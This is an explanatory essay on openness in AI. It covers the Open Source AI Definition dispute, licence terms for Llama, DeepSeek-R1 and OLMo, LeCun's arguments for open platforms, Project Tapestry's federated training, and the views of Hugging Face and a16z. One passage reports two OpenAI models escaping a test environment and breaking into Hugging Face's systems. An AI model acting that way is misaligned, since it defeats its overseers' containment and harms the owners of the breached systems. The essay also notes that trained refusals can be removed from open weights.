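# Yann LeCun and the advocates who call openness in AI a lasting principle

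## What does openness mean, and what exactly is disputed?

Openness in artificial intelligence means publishing some or all of what goes into an AI model, so that people outside the company that built it can run, examine and change it. Companies most often publish the weights (also called parameters), the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People can use a closed model only through its owner's products or paid interface. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was for some years the best-known large company publishing open models, which it called Llama. In October 2026 it published the weights of one strong model and kept a stronger one closed.

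Some observers have a general account of such conduct, the catch-up explanation: companies release weights mainly because they trail, and stop when they lead. A company with the fifth-best model cannot charge much for it, so giving the weights away forgoes little revenue. Doing so also attracts outside developers who build tools around the model and researchers who prefer an employer that lets them publish, and it puts some downward pressure on the leader's prices. Once the company has the best model, customers would pay for the weights, and publishing them would immediately give the product to every rival. The engineers and executives who praise openness may be sincere, and the company goes along with them as long as it forgoes little revenue by doing so. Their sincerity is therefore no evidence against the explanation. A company that leads and keeps publishing would be evidence against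 it, and so would one that closes its models while still behind.

Four prominent advocates hold that openness is right in itself, or beneficial in the long run, whoever is ahead. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in 2025 to start his own company. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, whose website is where developers publish and download open-weight models. The company sells services to businesses that use the site. Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, is a venture capital firm that makes money by investing in start-ups, including AI companies. The Open Source Initiative, by contrast, is a non-profit corporation founded in 1998 that sells no AI. It maintains the Open Source Definition, which programmers use to judge whether a software licence is open source.

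Arguments about these people tend to mix three claims: a value (AI ought to be open), a forecast (open AI will win) and a claim about motive (companies that open their models do so from conviction). A company's retreat from openness counts most directly against the claim about motive, and only for that company. It counts a little against the forecast, which is about the whole field and can still hold if other firms take that company's place. If every company that reached the front closed its models, the forecast would be in serious trouble. The retreat doesn't count against the value, just as a hospital that stops publishing its infection rates gives nobody a reason to think that hospitals should keep them secret. The exception is an advocate who defends openness because it benefits the company that practises it. That advocate's case for the value depends on the forecast, so evidence against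 the forecast weakens both.

### What a release can contain

A developer who has only a model's weights can run it on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. To see how the model was made, they also need the training code (the programs that filtered the data and carried out the training) and the training data, which for a language model is mostly text. The licence sets the legal terms for using whatever is released. Most companies publish some of these and withhold the rest. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework therefore grades releases in three tiers. *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, written by lawyers and published by Wolters Kluwer, favours this approach over a single pass-or-fail test.

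*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows why access to training data matters. The paper comes from work on the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and it calls a release "fully open" only if it includes the data and code from every stage. It notes that much public research on teaching models to reason starts from open-weight models whose earlier training data nobody outside has seen. If that data included the test questions, scores can rise without better reasoning, and spurious rewards can even work as well as rewards for correct answers. An outsider with only the weights has no good way to find out whether this happened.

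### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative tried to settle how much a developer must publish to earn the name. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition appeared on 28 October 2024. Under it, an open source AI system is one that anyone may use for any purpose without asking permission, study, modify, and share with or without changes. These four freedoms come from the free software movement. They are worth little to someone who lacks the materials, so the developer must also supply what programmers call the preferred form for making modifications:

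- the parameters, on terms that the Initiative approves;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code and settings for filtering the data;
- "data information", detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

Data information means a full description of all the training data, including data the developer cannot share. It covers where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or available from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it.

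The list does not include the data itself, and most of the dispute is about that omission. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defend it partly on legal grounds. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patient records but not to share them. Copyright and the protection of Indigenous knowledge raise similar obstacles, and "public domain" means different things in different countries, so a developer who feels safe using a text cannot promise that someone abroad can use it safely. The Initiative argues that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche while closed competitors trained on everything. It also makes a conceptual argument that models differ from conventional software. Programmers write the Linux kernel line by line and can rebuild it exactly from its source, whereas nobody writes a model's behaviour, and people who want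 to modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data. Volunteers who took part in the drafting ranked the code for training and data processing above the data in importance for modifying a model.

Free-software critics objected to the definition. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, called it "terrible". He argued that for a neural network "the training data is the source code", so a standard that lets developers keep that data secret makes no sense. He would call such releases "open weights" instead of "open source". *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, which Bradley M. Kühn (2024) wrote for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends software users' rights, objects that the public cannot reproduce a system from a description of its data. Kühn blamed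 the drafting process, in which the Initiative decided in advance that a definition would be pointless if no existing system could meet it. He argued that this gave influence to companies that stood to gain from the label. Kühn is less sure than Schneier about the right answer. He thinks freely licensed, public training data is the ideal but doubts that anyone yet knows whether it is the only acceptable arrangement, and he wanted the definition reissued as recommendations.

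The Free Software Foundation, the older organisation that originated the four freedoms, has taken the stricter position. In February 2025, its staff members Zoë Kooyman and Krzysztof Siewicz presented slides at FOSDEM, a developers' conference in Brussels, that included the sentence "Training data should be free". In March 2026, according to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, the foundation urged developers to share "complete training inputs" with every user. A proposal before the developers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, would likewise have excluded some models that the Initiative's definition may allow.

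Part of this dispute comes from loose drafting. Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's executive director at the time, answered in the comments under Schneier's post that a developer must release "all the data that one can legally share". In its answers to questions, the Open Source Initiative likewise says that open data "must be shared". But the text of the definition requires only a description and a listing. A developer could follow it and still withhold data that it was free to publish. This is the loophole Schneier had in mind, and the medical example does not justify it.

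The other defence was that the standard had to be realistic. In the announcement by the Open Source Initiative (2024), Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, warned against a "gold standard" that no model builder would meet. But Ai2 had published OLMo with its entire training corpus eight months earlier. Bdeir's point is a stronger objection to Kühn's ideal, since much of Ai2's corpus is text crawled from the web, most of which its writers never released under a free licence.

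Meta objected from the opposite side. "There is no single open source AI definition," its spokesperson said in a statement reproduced in Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024), because earlier definitions do not cover the complexities of modern models. The company also defended its licence restrictions as a safety measure. Its point about complexity is fair, and is why the Initiative wrote a new definition, but it does little to support calling Llama open source, given those restrictions.

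Delangue welcomed the definition, particularly because it drew attention to training data. The Open Source Initiative named Hugging Face among the organisations it would work with to refine the "practical implementation" in 2025. Kühn announced that he would run for the Initiative's board to get the definition repealed. *The open source ai definition 1.0* was still the version on the Initiative's website in August 2026.

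### Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo put to the test

| Requirement | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | DeepSeek-R1 | OLMo (Ai2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full code for training and data processing | No | No | Yes |
| Data information | No | No | Yes, and the data too |
| Anyone may use it for any purpose | No | Yes | Yes |

Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, fails on both its materials and its terms. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) compares the licence with its predecessor line by line. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse at its "sole discretion". Because the count is taken at the release date, a start-up that passes the limit later keeps its rights, and the clause affects only companies that were already very large, namely Meta's rivals.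 Everyone else must follow Meta's list of forbidden uses, display the words "Built with Llama", and put "Llama" at the front of the name of any model they distribute that they trained with Llama or its outputs. Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property loses the licence. Meta dropped one restriction from the previous version, a ban on using Llama to improve other companies' language models.

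The 700-million clause would disqualify even a text editor from being open source. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* therefore sets the new AI definition aside and applies the old software rules, under which a licence may not discriminate against users or restrict fields of use. Llama 3's licence breaks both rules and denies users the freedom to use the model for any purpose. In its earlier *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Initiative had dismissed Llama 2 as "resources available to some users under some conditions". The later article overstates one point when it says that newer Llama licences shut out everyone in the European Union. The 3.1 licence has no such clause, and the exclusion in the Llama 4 licence, which a user of the Initiative's forum quoted, concerns multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The Initiative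 called on LeCun by name to get the licence changed. He had been calling Llama open source for years, in a looser sense than the Initiative's.

DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, comes under the MIT License, a short, permissive standard text that allows commercial use, as *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025) records. Its technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the method in detail. It explains how the first version of the model wrote 16 answers to each question and learned from those that scored above the group's average, and it gives the learning rate and the number of training steps. But two researchers at the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, found that DeepSeek had not published its code, its training data or a clear list of datasets. An analyst for the Open Source Initiative confirmed to them that the model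 does not meet the definition. Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to fill in the missing parts, Fortune (2025) reported. R1 is freer than Llama for a business that wants to adapt a model and sell the result, but neither is much help to a researcher who wants to know what a model learned from.

When the Initiative's volunteers tried out the definition on existing models, OLMo passed, as did Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, and Google's T5, though the Initiative insists that these results "are not certifications". *OLMo* (2024) lists what Ai2 released: training code, logs, more than 500 snapshots of the weights during training, the full corpus, and tools that show which data the model saw at each step. Ai2 has continued this practice with Olmo 3, whose data Ettinger and colleagues also published. Their best model, at 32 billion parameters, comes close to Qwen 3, a Chinese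 open-weight model of the same size. They estimate that training cost $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a "skilled person" would need money as well as skill to rebuild such a system.

### What the label is worth in law

In most places the label "open source" has no legal force. As Kühn points out, the Initiative holds no trademark on the term, so it can do little more than complain about Meta's usage. In the European Union, however, the AI Act exempts open source models from several documentation duties. According to Wolters Kluwer, the licence must allow "access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model", which is close to the four freedoms. The heise article *Open Source Initiative presents AI definition* adds that models with too high a risk keep certain obligations, and that a provider who charges a fee for the model cannot claim open source status.

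The Act is less strict about data than the Initiative. It requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, whether or not their models are open source, but the template that the EU's AI Office presented in January 2025 called for much less detail than the Initiative's "data information" requirement. R1 has an MIT licence and public weights, so it could plausibly count as open source under the Act while failing the Initiative's test. Llama's user limit and forbidden uses are hard to reconcile with either standard.

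Both tests apply to one release at a time. Ai2 passes with OLMo but has not promised to release its next model on the same terms. Meta could put Llama under the MIT License and still close every model it trains afterwards. The definition specifies what a company must publish to call a model open source, but it is no basis for predicting which companies will keep doing so.

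## Why does Yann LeCun say AI platforms must be open?

LeCun expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and he thinks it would be dangerous for a handful of companies to own all of them. He made this case on 23 June 2026 in a keynote at UN Open Source Week in New York, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He had already made most of this argument in December 2024, while still at Meta, when he told the UN Security Council (*9821st meeting*, 2024) that foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to particular uses) must be free and open source, and that data centres around the world should train them together. In both speeches he appealed to the history of the internet and described much the same dangers.

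In 2024 LeCun credited Meta with a leading role and cited 650 million downloads of Llama and 85,000 models derived from it. He called the derived models open source, though Meta's licence restrictions carry over to them. In 2026 he didn't mention Llama and instead recommended a project he had helped start after leaving Meta. He also corrected himself mid-sentence from "open source AI platforms" to "open AI platforms". The looser phrase fits his argument better, since most of it holds for any model whose weights anyone may download and fine-tune.

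### The argument from diversity

People already ask AI assistants questions they would once have taken to a library, and LeCun bases his argument on a forecast that smart glasses will let people keep an assistant with them all the time. The argument doesn't depend on the whole forecast coming true. If assistants supplied even half of what people learn about the world, it would still matter a great deal who controlled them.

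He then says that no AI system is unbiased. Developers have to choose which texts a model learns from and which answers to reward, and any choice favours some languages and opinions over others. The AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* cites 2023 work by Durmus and colleagues, who found that language models default to American and European opinions and that translating the question doesn't fully correct this. English is the first language of about 5% of people, but speakers at the Alliance's event said it makes up 40 to 50% of web text.

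*For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that LeCun also worries about AI platforms being owned by big technology companies on the American West Coast and in China. This roughly matches who makes the strongest models. Of the eight leading developers that researcher Nathan Lambert ranked in July in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026), five were American (counting Google DeepMind) and three were Chinese. LeCun calls the models trained in other countries good but not great, and he expects people to use whichever system is best.

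LeCun concludes that people need many AI assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers. He says most countries can't afford to build a strong model from scratch, so the only way to get many assistants is for each country to adapt a shared open model.

The last step of LeCun's argument is the weakest, because competing closed models would also give people a choice. A company that wants customers in Vietnam has a reason to make its model good at Vietnamese, and owners of closed models can let customers adjust a model's tone and values through instructions or paid fine-tuning. That might be enough for large, rich markets, but it works less well for a language whose speakers have little money to spend, or for a government or newspaper that wants something the owner forbids.

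Competition also does little to protect access. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using Fable and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. A dozen competing American companies could all have had to obey the same kind of order. But a user who has already downloaded a model's weights can keep running it whatever the US government decides. So AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run and adapt AI without depending on a foreign company or government, is a stronger argument for open weights than diversity itself.

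LeCun's own remedy could reduce diversity. If hundreds of assistants descend from one global model, they may share its blind spots, like newspapers that all rewrite copy from one news agency. His answer is to train that model on material from every culture and let each community tune it afterwards. Researchers can test whether this tuning changes the model deeply enough, and his own project has begun to do so.

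### Will AI go the way of the internet's servers?

LeCun also predicts that open models will displace proprietary ones. In the late 1990s, he said in the keynote, anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines from Sun Microsystems, Dell or Hewlett Packard that ran the maker's own operating system. A few years later, commodity hardware and open source software, chiefly Linux, had replaced them. He expects AI to follow because open platforms are cheaper, more secure and easier to run on one's own premises. In 2024 he went further, saying that infrastructure software "always" ends up open source. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, cites the same history and adds that the US military relies on open source software.

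The core of the story is right, and Sun is a good example of it, but Dell is a bad one because it sold the commodity machines that displaced Sun's. LeCun's claim to the Security Council that the internet and mobile networks are "entirely" open source is also too strong. Equipment makers run a good deal of proprietary software on top of Linux in mobile networks, and cloud companies such as Amazon built very profitable closed services on it. LeCun himself made an exception of the iPhone in 2026. The history supports the narrower claim that one layer of the system became open and cheap while companies went on charging for the layers above. If AI followed that pattern, the models could become free while the assistants people use remained closed, and LeCun's worry about who filters information would still apply.

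Models also differ from Linux in how people improve them. A programmer can fix a fault in Linux by sending in a few lines of code, and thousands of such contributions add up. Small contributions to a language model don't add up in the same way. One organisation usually trains the model in a long, expensive run, and outsiders who fine-tune it produce thousands of variants that don't combine into a better original.

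More recent evidence supports LeCun's forecast better than Linux does. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights within two weeks. Interconnects estimated that K3 cut open models' lag behind the best closed models to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. Linux could win without being the best operating system because it was good enough and free. If the same holds for AI, a lag of a few months matters little, but LeCun weakens this argument when he says that people will use the best system.

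### Are free models dumping?

Kimi K3 also set off a dispute about how free models affect companies that sell theirs. On 17 July Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser who now works on strategy at OpenAI, argued in a post reproduced by onusoz (2026) that open-weight models discourage further investment in AI. If customers can get a model that is nearly as good for free, the leading laboratories earn less and investors have less reason to pay for the next data centre. Others compared this to dumping, in which exporters sell goods below cost and ruin producers abroad. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026), the investor Haseeb Qureshi tried to make the strongest case for the dumping argument while opposing any state intervention.

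LeCun replied with a list of software that people and companies had given away without anyone calling it dumping, including Linux, the Apache web server, and Meta's own Llama and PyTorch, a programming toolkit that researchers widely use to build models. The list shows that giving software away isn't suspect in itself, but it doesn't address the point about investment. By LeCun's account, free software destroyed the business of the companies that sold server systems. This turned out well because Linux kept improving without their revenue.

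One objection is that frontier models may not follow the path of open-source software, because training one costs far more than writing ordinary software and developers must pay again for every generation. In a May 2026 design document, the AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition that LeCun advises, estimates that only organisations with budgets above $200 million can train such models in the usual centralised way; PyTorch and Apache needed no comparable budget.

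Lambert agrees with Ball that free models squeeze the laboratories' margins and will slow the arrival of the most powerful systems, but he welcomes the delay because he thinks it gives society time to prepare and leaves less power with a few firms. He doesn't expect the effect to bring down OpenAI or Anthropic. Ball expects governments to end up paying for AI as public infrastructure, which he finds dystopian. LeCun asked the Security Council for something similar in 2024, when he urged governments and companies to provide supercomputers in several regions for training a common model. Ball and LeCun agree to a surprising extent about where open models lead, but disagree about whether that outcome is desirable. OpenAI would lose money if open models led there, which is a reason to check Ball's argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

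### Project Tapestry

LeCun's proposal for sharing the cost is Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance launched in April 2026 with him as chief science adviser. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) he concedes that open weights alone are not enough: most of the world downloads the result, and almost nobody shapes how it is made. Tapestry's partners would train one model together by federated training, in which several owners exchange parameters and keep their data to themselves. Wampler (2026), in *Consortium Training*, explains the idea with phones that learn to recognise faces without sending anyone's photographs to the manufacturer. A round of the standard method, federated averaging, goes as follows:

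1. A coordinator sends the same model to every partner.
2. Each partner trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each partner sends back the changed parameters.
4. The coordinator averages them and sends out the result for the next round.

In the average, as *Federated training process* sets out, each partner counts in proportion to the number of examples it trained on. Suppose that one parameter starts at 1.00, and that three partners holding 50%, 30% and 20% of the data train it to 1.20, 0.90 and 1.10. Its new value is

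0.5 × 1.20 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 1.10 = 0.60 + 0.27 + 0.22 = 1.09.

The coordinator repeats this calculation for each of the model's billions of parameters. The partner with 30% of the data would have lowered this parameter, but gets it back higher than it started. That partner may then train the shared model further for its own use, which is how Tapestry plans to reconcile one common model with many national ones.

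Tapestry adapts this method. The AI Alliance calls ordinary federated learning the wrong fit because engineers designed it for huge numbers of small devices that send small, frequent updates. Tapestry is meant for dozens of large computing centres, each training for hundreds or thousands of steps before reporting. The centres send only their changes, here +0.20, −0.10 and +0.10. The weighted average is +0.09, so adding it would again give 1.09. In DiLoCo, the published method Tapestry draws on, the coordinator instead uses the average as a direction and decides how far to move. In the simplest case, moving 0.7 times the average would give 1.063.

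Tapestry is also meant to stop any partner from dominating. The prototype described in the AI Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC* can reject poor contributions and cap a single partner's influence. In the example, if the cap were 40% and the excess went to the other two partners in proportion to their data, plain averaging would give about 1.07. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) says that engineers at the May planning workshop in Paris also wanted a way to review each contribution and undo it later, much as open source programmers do with code.

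So far the partners have shown that the exchange works on a small scale. On 1 September 2026 the AI Alliance completed two trials across four sites, run with BharatGen, an Indian AI programme, and Monash University in Australia. The sites trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data. When a connection failed, the site continued with the latest update it had. But the collaboration was rather one-sided, because the Indian site had better hardware, finished its data first and took in only a couple of updates from its Australian peer.

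Tapestry has not yet trained its own base model. The roadmap schedules a small one for the end of 2026 and an attempt at frontier scale for summer 2027 or later, if the money, computing power and data are available. LeCun told the UN audience that the main hardware suppliers, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel, were taking part, but the consortium's September list of members includes no chip maker.

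In early trials, further training on culturally specific data changed how a model answered surveys about values but didn't significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. LeCun's diversity argument requires more than a model that gives Indian answers to a questionnaire but American advice to everyone who asks for help. The Alliance made closing this gap a goal for the autumn, but its project has not yet shown that a shared model can lead to truly different assistants, as it was meant to do.

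Slow connections between partners are another difficulty. Chips inside one data centre exchange terabytes a second. A model the size of Kimi K3, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 5.6 terabytes and would take more than twelve hours to send over a connection of one gigabit a second. Partners could train for longer between exchanges, but in the September trials, halving the number of merges while keeping total training constant made the result about a third worse. Large partners can buy faster connections or compress what they send, but this would be hardest for the poorer countries that LeCun most wants to include.

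Keeping the data on site doesn't guarantee that it stays secret either. Parameters change in response to particular examples, and the design document cites researchers who reconstructed training data from the updates of a single step. Changes accumulated over thousands of steps reveal less because each example contributes only a small part, but the Alliance says only that the risk is lower. The finished model can also memorise private text and repeat it to users. Engineers can limit both problems with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single example has much influence, though this usually lowers the model's quality. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical site assigns this work to a security group, and the prototype comes with no claim of formal privacy. A hospital that can't legally share its records should want protection beyond sharing only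 parameters.

### The printing press and the safety objection

The best-known objection to open weights is that criminals and hostile governments can download them too. LeCun said in the keynote that people in industry and academia had widely overstated the dangers. He compared limiting access to AI on security grounds with limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". In 2024 he had used the press only to illustrate what AI could do for knowledge. By June 2026 he was using it to criticize limits on access, and a few days before the keynote he applied the comparison to the American block on Anthropic's models. He had already called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "preposterous" while still at Meta, according to OODA Loop's *Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk*.

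LeCun gave his reasons in the conversation after the keynote, which Richardson (2026) summarised in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*. He argued that language models aren't yet smart and so aren't dangerous, that a recipe for a weapon is not a weapon, and that defenders tend to keep up with attackers. He sees the concentration of power as the serious danger.

The point about recipes has some force for biological weapons, which also require materials and laboratory skill. It has much less for cyberattacks, where the instructions and the weapon are both code. In the same keynote, LeCun named coding as one of two fields in which language models *are* smart, because a computer can check automatically whether a program works. An attacker can also check automatically whether a break-in worked. The printing press comparison fails for cyberattacks too, because a model connected to the right tools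 can carry out many of the steps of a break-in, while a book can only explain them.

LeCun told the Security Council that open source platforms have historically been more secure than proprietary ones. That claim concerns the safety of the software's users, but the objection to open weights is that those users might harm others.

A better test is marginal risk, the harm that releasing weights adds to what closed models and other existing tools already make possible. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, used this standard in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. That December, LeCun similarly said there was no evidence that current AI posed a significantly greater threat than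 search engines and textbooks. Even Ball wrote that models like Kimi K3 make the world a bit more dangerous, but not so much that people will really notice, though he expects that they eventually will.

The standard is sensible, but it can miss a large change made in small steps that each look harmless, because every model already released counts as an existing tool when someone judges the next one. A company can fix a dangerous flaw in a closed model or suspend a customer, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A model's refusals also come from training, so anyone with the weights can train them away. A developer therefore has to judge what a model will make possible for years, including with tools that don't exist yet.

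In Interconnects, Lambert proposes a compromise that LeCun has not adopted. Closed models would stay some months ahead of open ones, giving people time to find out what the closed models can do and strengthen defences. Lambert thought that even Mythos, the Anthropic model that had caused the most alarm, would have done relatively minor harm if released openly in July 2026, but he didn't expect this to hold for much stronger models. His plan depends on open developers continuing to trail, so it would no longer work if LeCun's collaborative model surpassed the closed ones, as LeCun hopes.

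LeCun could fairly reply that closed models can be misused too. An attacker could pair automated tools with a cheap open model or buy illicitly resold access to a closed one. Many attacks of either kind would exploit familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software, and good security practice would stop them.

Still, a company can close a resold account once it discovers it, but it cannot shut off a model running on an attacker's own machine. Only the potential victims can defend against those attackers, and many of them have neglected good security practice for years.

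## Why do Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz expect openness to last?

Clem Delangue expects openness to last mainly because closed models cost too much. In a 2026 interview with Turing Post, an AI newsletter, he estimated that 99% of today's AI work goes to large proprietary models, and said he could imagine that share falling to about 5%. Smaller specialised models, many running on the customer's own machines, would handle the rest of the work. He thinks companies began with the big closed services because they were easy to use, and that many can't keep increasing their spending on them. The 99% is a rough figure, but his argument depends only on the direction of the change.

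Delangue wants open models mainly because power would otherwise be too concentrated. Without them, he says, only OpenAI, Anthropic and the big technology companies could build AI, and they would capture the profits without creating enough jobs to replace the ones AI destroys. He talks mostly about who gets to build things and earn money from them, whereas LeCun worries about who filters what people read. Neither worry gives a company a reason to pay for training a model and then give it away.

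Shared research might give labs a lasting reason to stay open. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* reports that Delangue told CNBC that Chinese labs build on each other's published work, while the major American ones are "building in silos". A lab that can read its competitors' results needn't pay to repeat their experiments. His example in the Turing Post interview is the transformer, the model design that Google published and OpenAI then used for ChatGPT. The example is awkward for his argument, because Google paid for the research and a competitor launched the famous product. Publishing saves the field money overall, but each lab does best if it keeps its own work private while the others publish.

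Delangue also calls it "totally fine" for companies to keep their models closed, and objects only when they give safety as the reason and the real one is commercial. He advises them to publish a paper, part of a dataset or a small model while keeping the big one closed, because this helps them hire and makes them more credible. A company could follow that advice and still behave as the catch-up explanation predicts. His forecast is about the whole field, so it doesn't require any particular company to stay open.

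### Engines, cars and steel

When Turing Post suggested to Delangue that open models may never catch up with closed ones, he answered that this compares an engine with a car. Customers of a closed service get a model together with tools, software that manages each task, and sometimes several other models they don't see. He added that developers had tuned many open coding programs for closed services, so an open model looks worse than it is when used in one of those programs. This is a fair complaint about benchmarks. But most customers want a complete product, which the closed labs sell, so his comparison also helps explain why customers stay with them.

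He got a better argument in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web reports that commercial American models refused to analyse the logs because the logs contained attack code. Hugging Face's staff instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, so the exposed passwords never left the company. This is only one incident, and closed labs could offer approved defenders a less restricted model. But defenders would still have to get approval before an attack and send their data to someone else during it.

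Delangue uses a second comparison to argue that governments should regulate what people do with AI, not model weights. He likens weights to steel, services that sell access to a model to engine suppliers, and finished applications to cars. "We don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars," he wrote. He would hold service providers to security and transparency standards because they can watch for abuse. He thinks an application for hiring staff should obey employment law whichever model it runs on.

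His first comparison treats the weights as an engine, and his second treats them as steel, which is further from a finished car. The engine is the better comparison, because a steel mill's customer needs a factory to make a car, while someone who downloads a model can often have it running within minutes. Hugging Face employs part of the team behind llama.cpp, a free program that Delangue praises for making this easy on almost any hardware. If a criminal runs a model at home, no service provider can watch for abuse. *Responsibility follows control* proposes layered rules instead, each applying to whoever controls a particular decision, as governments regulate car makers, drivers and bars separately. The paper would let a government block the release of a model, but only rarely.

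### Andreessen Horowitz's programme

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published its case in April 2026 in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue there that start-ups and researchers will build on open models because these models are cheap and easy to modify, and that whoever supplies the models will shape the technology built on them. They use "open source" more loosely than the Open Source Initiative does, for a range of releases that includes model weights alone.

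They want the government to promote such models by:

- speaking up for them, so that developers don't fear a later crackdown;
- considering them on equal terms when it buys software;
- publishing its own code and AI tools;
- paying for research and for shared computing power, partly through a new national institute.

In the other half of their programme, Ramaswamy and Perault want lawmakers to protect open developers by punishing harmful uses and not holding developers liable for what others do with their models. They oppose outright bans and rules that an open developer can't obey, which they call bans in disguise. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take precautions against others modifying their models for harmful purposes. A company can try to do this while it runs the model itself, but it has very little control over modifications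 once it has published the weights.

Their example of a law requiring developers to revoke licences is less convincing. They say it would amount to a ban, because nobody can revoke an open source licence. That is true of licences such as the MIT License, but Llama, which is open in the loose sense that Ramaswamy and Perault use, has a licence that lapses for some users who sue Meta. A stronger objection to such a law is that revoking a licence doesn't delete anyone's copy.

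### What the three main figures measured

| Figure in the a16z paper | What lies behind it |
|---|---|
| 80% of developers using open source tools use Chinese ones | No named study |
| Chinese open models reached 30% of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025 | Share of text passing through one marketplace |
| Switching to open models would have saved consumers $25 billion in 2025 | A hypothetical calculation, scaled up from under 1% of the market |

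The 80% figure resembles an estimate that Martin Casado, who runs a16z's infrastructure fund, gave in 2025 about start-ups that pitch to the firm. If that is the source, the figure is an investor's impression of the companies he meets and is weak evidence about developers in general.

The 30% comes from a study that a16z wrote with OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can send requests to hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) counted tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. Chinese open models handled nearly 30% of tokens in their best weeks but averaged 13.0% over the year, while open models from elsewhere averaged 13.7%. Chinese models therefore made up about half of the year's open-model use on OpenRouter, well short of 80%, though their share was much higher in the peak weeks. The study also leaves out people who use OpenAI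 directly or run a model at home, so "all AI usage" is an overstatement.

The figure is also out of date, and a newer one is more favourable to a16z. Chinese open models had passed 50% of OpenRouter's usage by mid-2026, according to Asplund in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Hugging Face (2026) instead measured downloads from its own site and found that Chinese models accounted for 41% over the previous year. That isn't a count of users either, because automated systems download the same models repeatedly.

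The $25 billion comes from Nagle and Yue (2025), *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. They looked for cases on OpenRouter where a customer used a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. If all those customers had switched, they would have saved between $104 million and $146 million in 2025. Nagle and Yue then applied the same proportion to one survey's estimate of the whole market, $35.1 billion, and got $24.8 billion. Other assumptions gave results from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

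These savings are hypothetical. Eastwood explains in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the estimate leaves out the cost of switching, which can be high for a company that has built its products around one closed model. Customers may also have chosen closed models for good reasons that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability or distrust of a foreign developer. Nagle himself says that OpenRouter attracts people who are unusually willing to try open models.

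The study also counts against Delangue's forecast. Closed models cost about six times as much on average, yet customers used them for 80% of their tokens, and they earned more than 95% of the revenue. If customers chose on price alone, many would already have switched to open models. Judging by OpenRouter's figures for 2026, a good number now have, at least among customers who find it easy to switch.

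### From competition to China

In November 2024, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, published a joint statement with Microsoft's leaders that defended open source AI mainly as a way for start-ups to compete. The firm has since given priority to competition with China. In January 2026, a16z's *From Code Search to AI Agents* blamed "regulatory fear" for killing American open models and handing the field to Chinese labs. The April paper opens with the struggle over who will supply the world's AI infrastructure, though it still argues that open models lower prices and help small companies.

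The complaint about regulation is only partly convincing. Most of the proposals that a16z feared failed, and the federal review of open weights ended in July 2024 without recommending restrictions, though uncertainty may still have discouraged some developers. The catch-up explanation accounts for companies' choices at least as well as fear of regulators does. The American labs with the best models had the most sales to lose by publishing them, while Chinese companies had fewer foreign customers to lose and a reputation to build. Baidu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that had preferred closed models, turned to open releases in 2025 after DeepSeek-R1 became famous.

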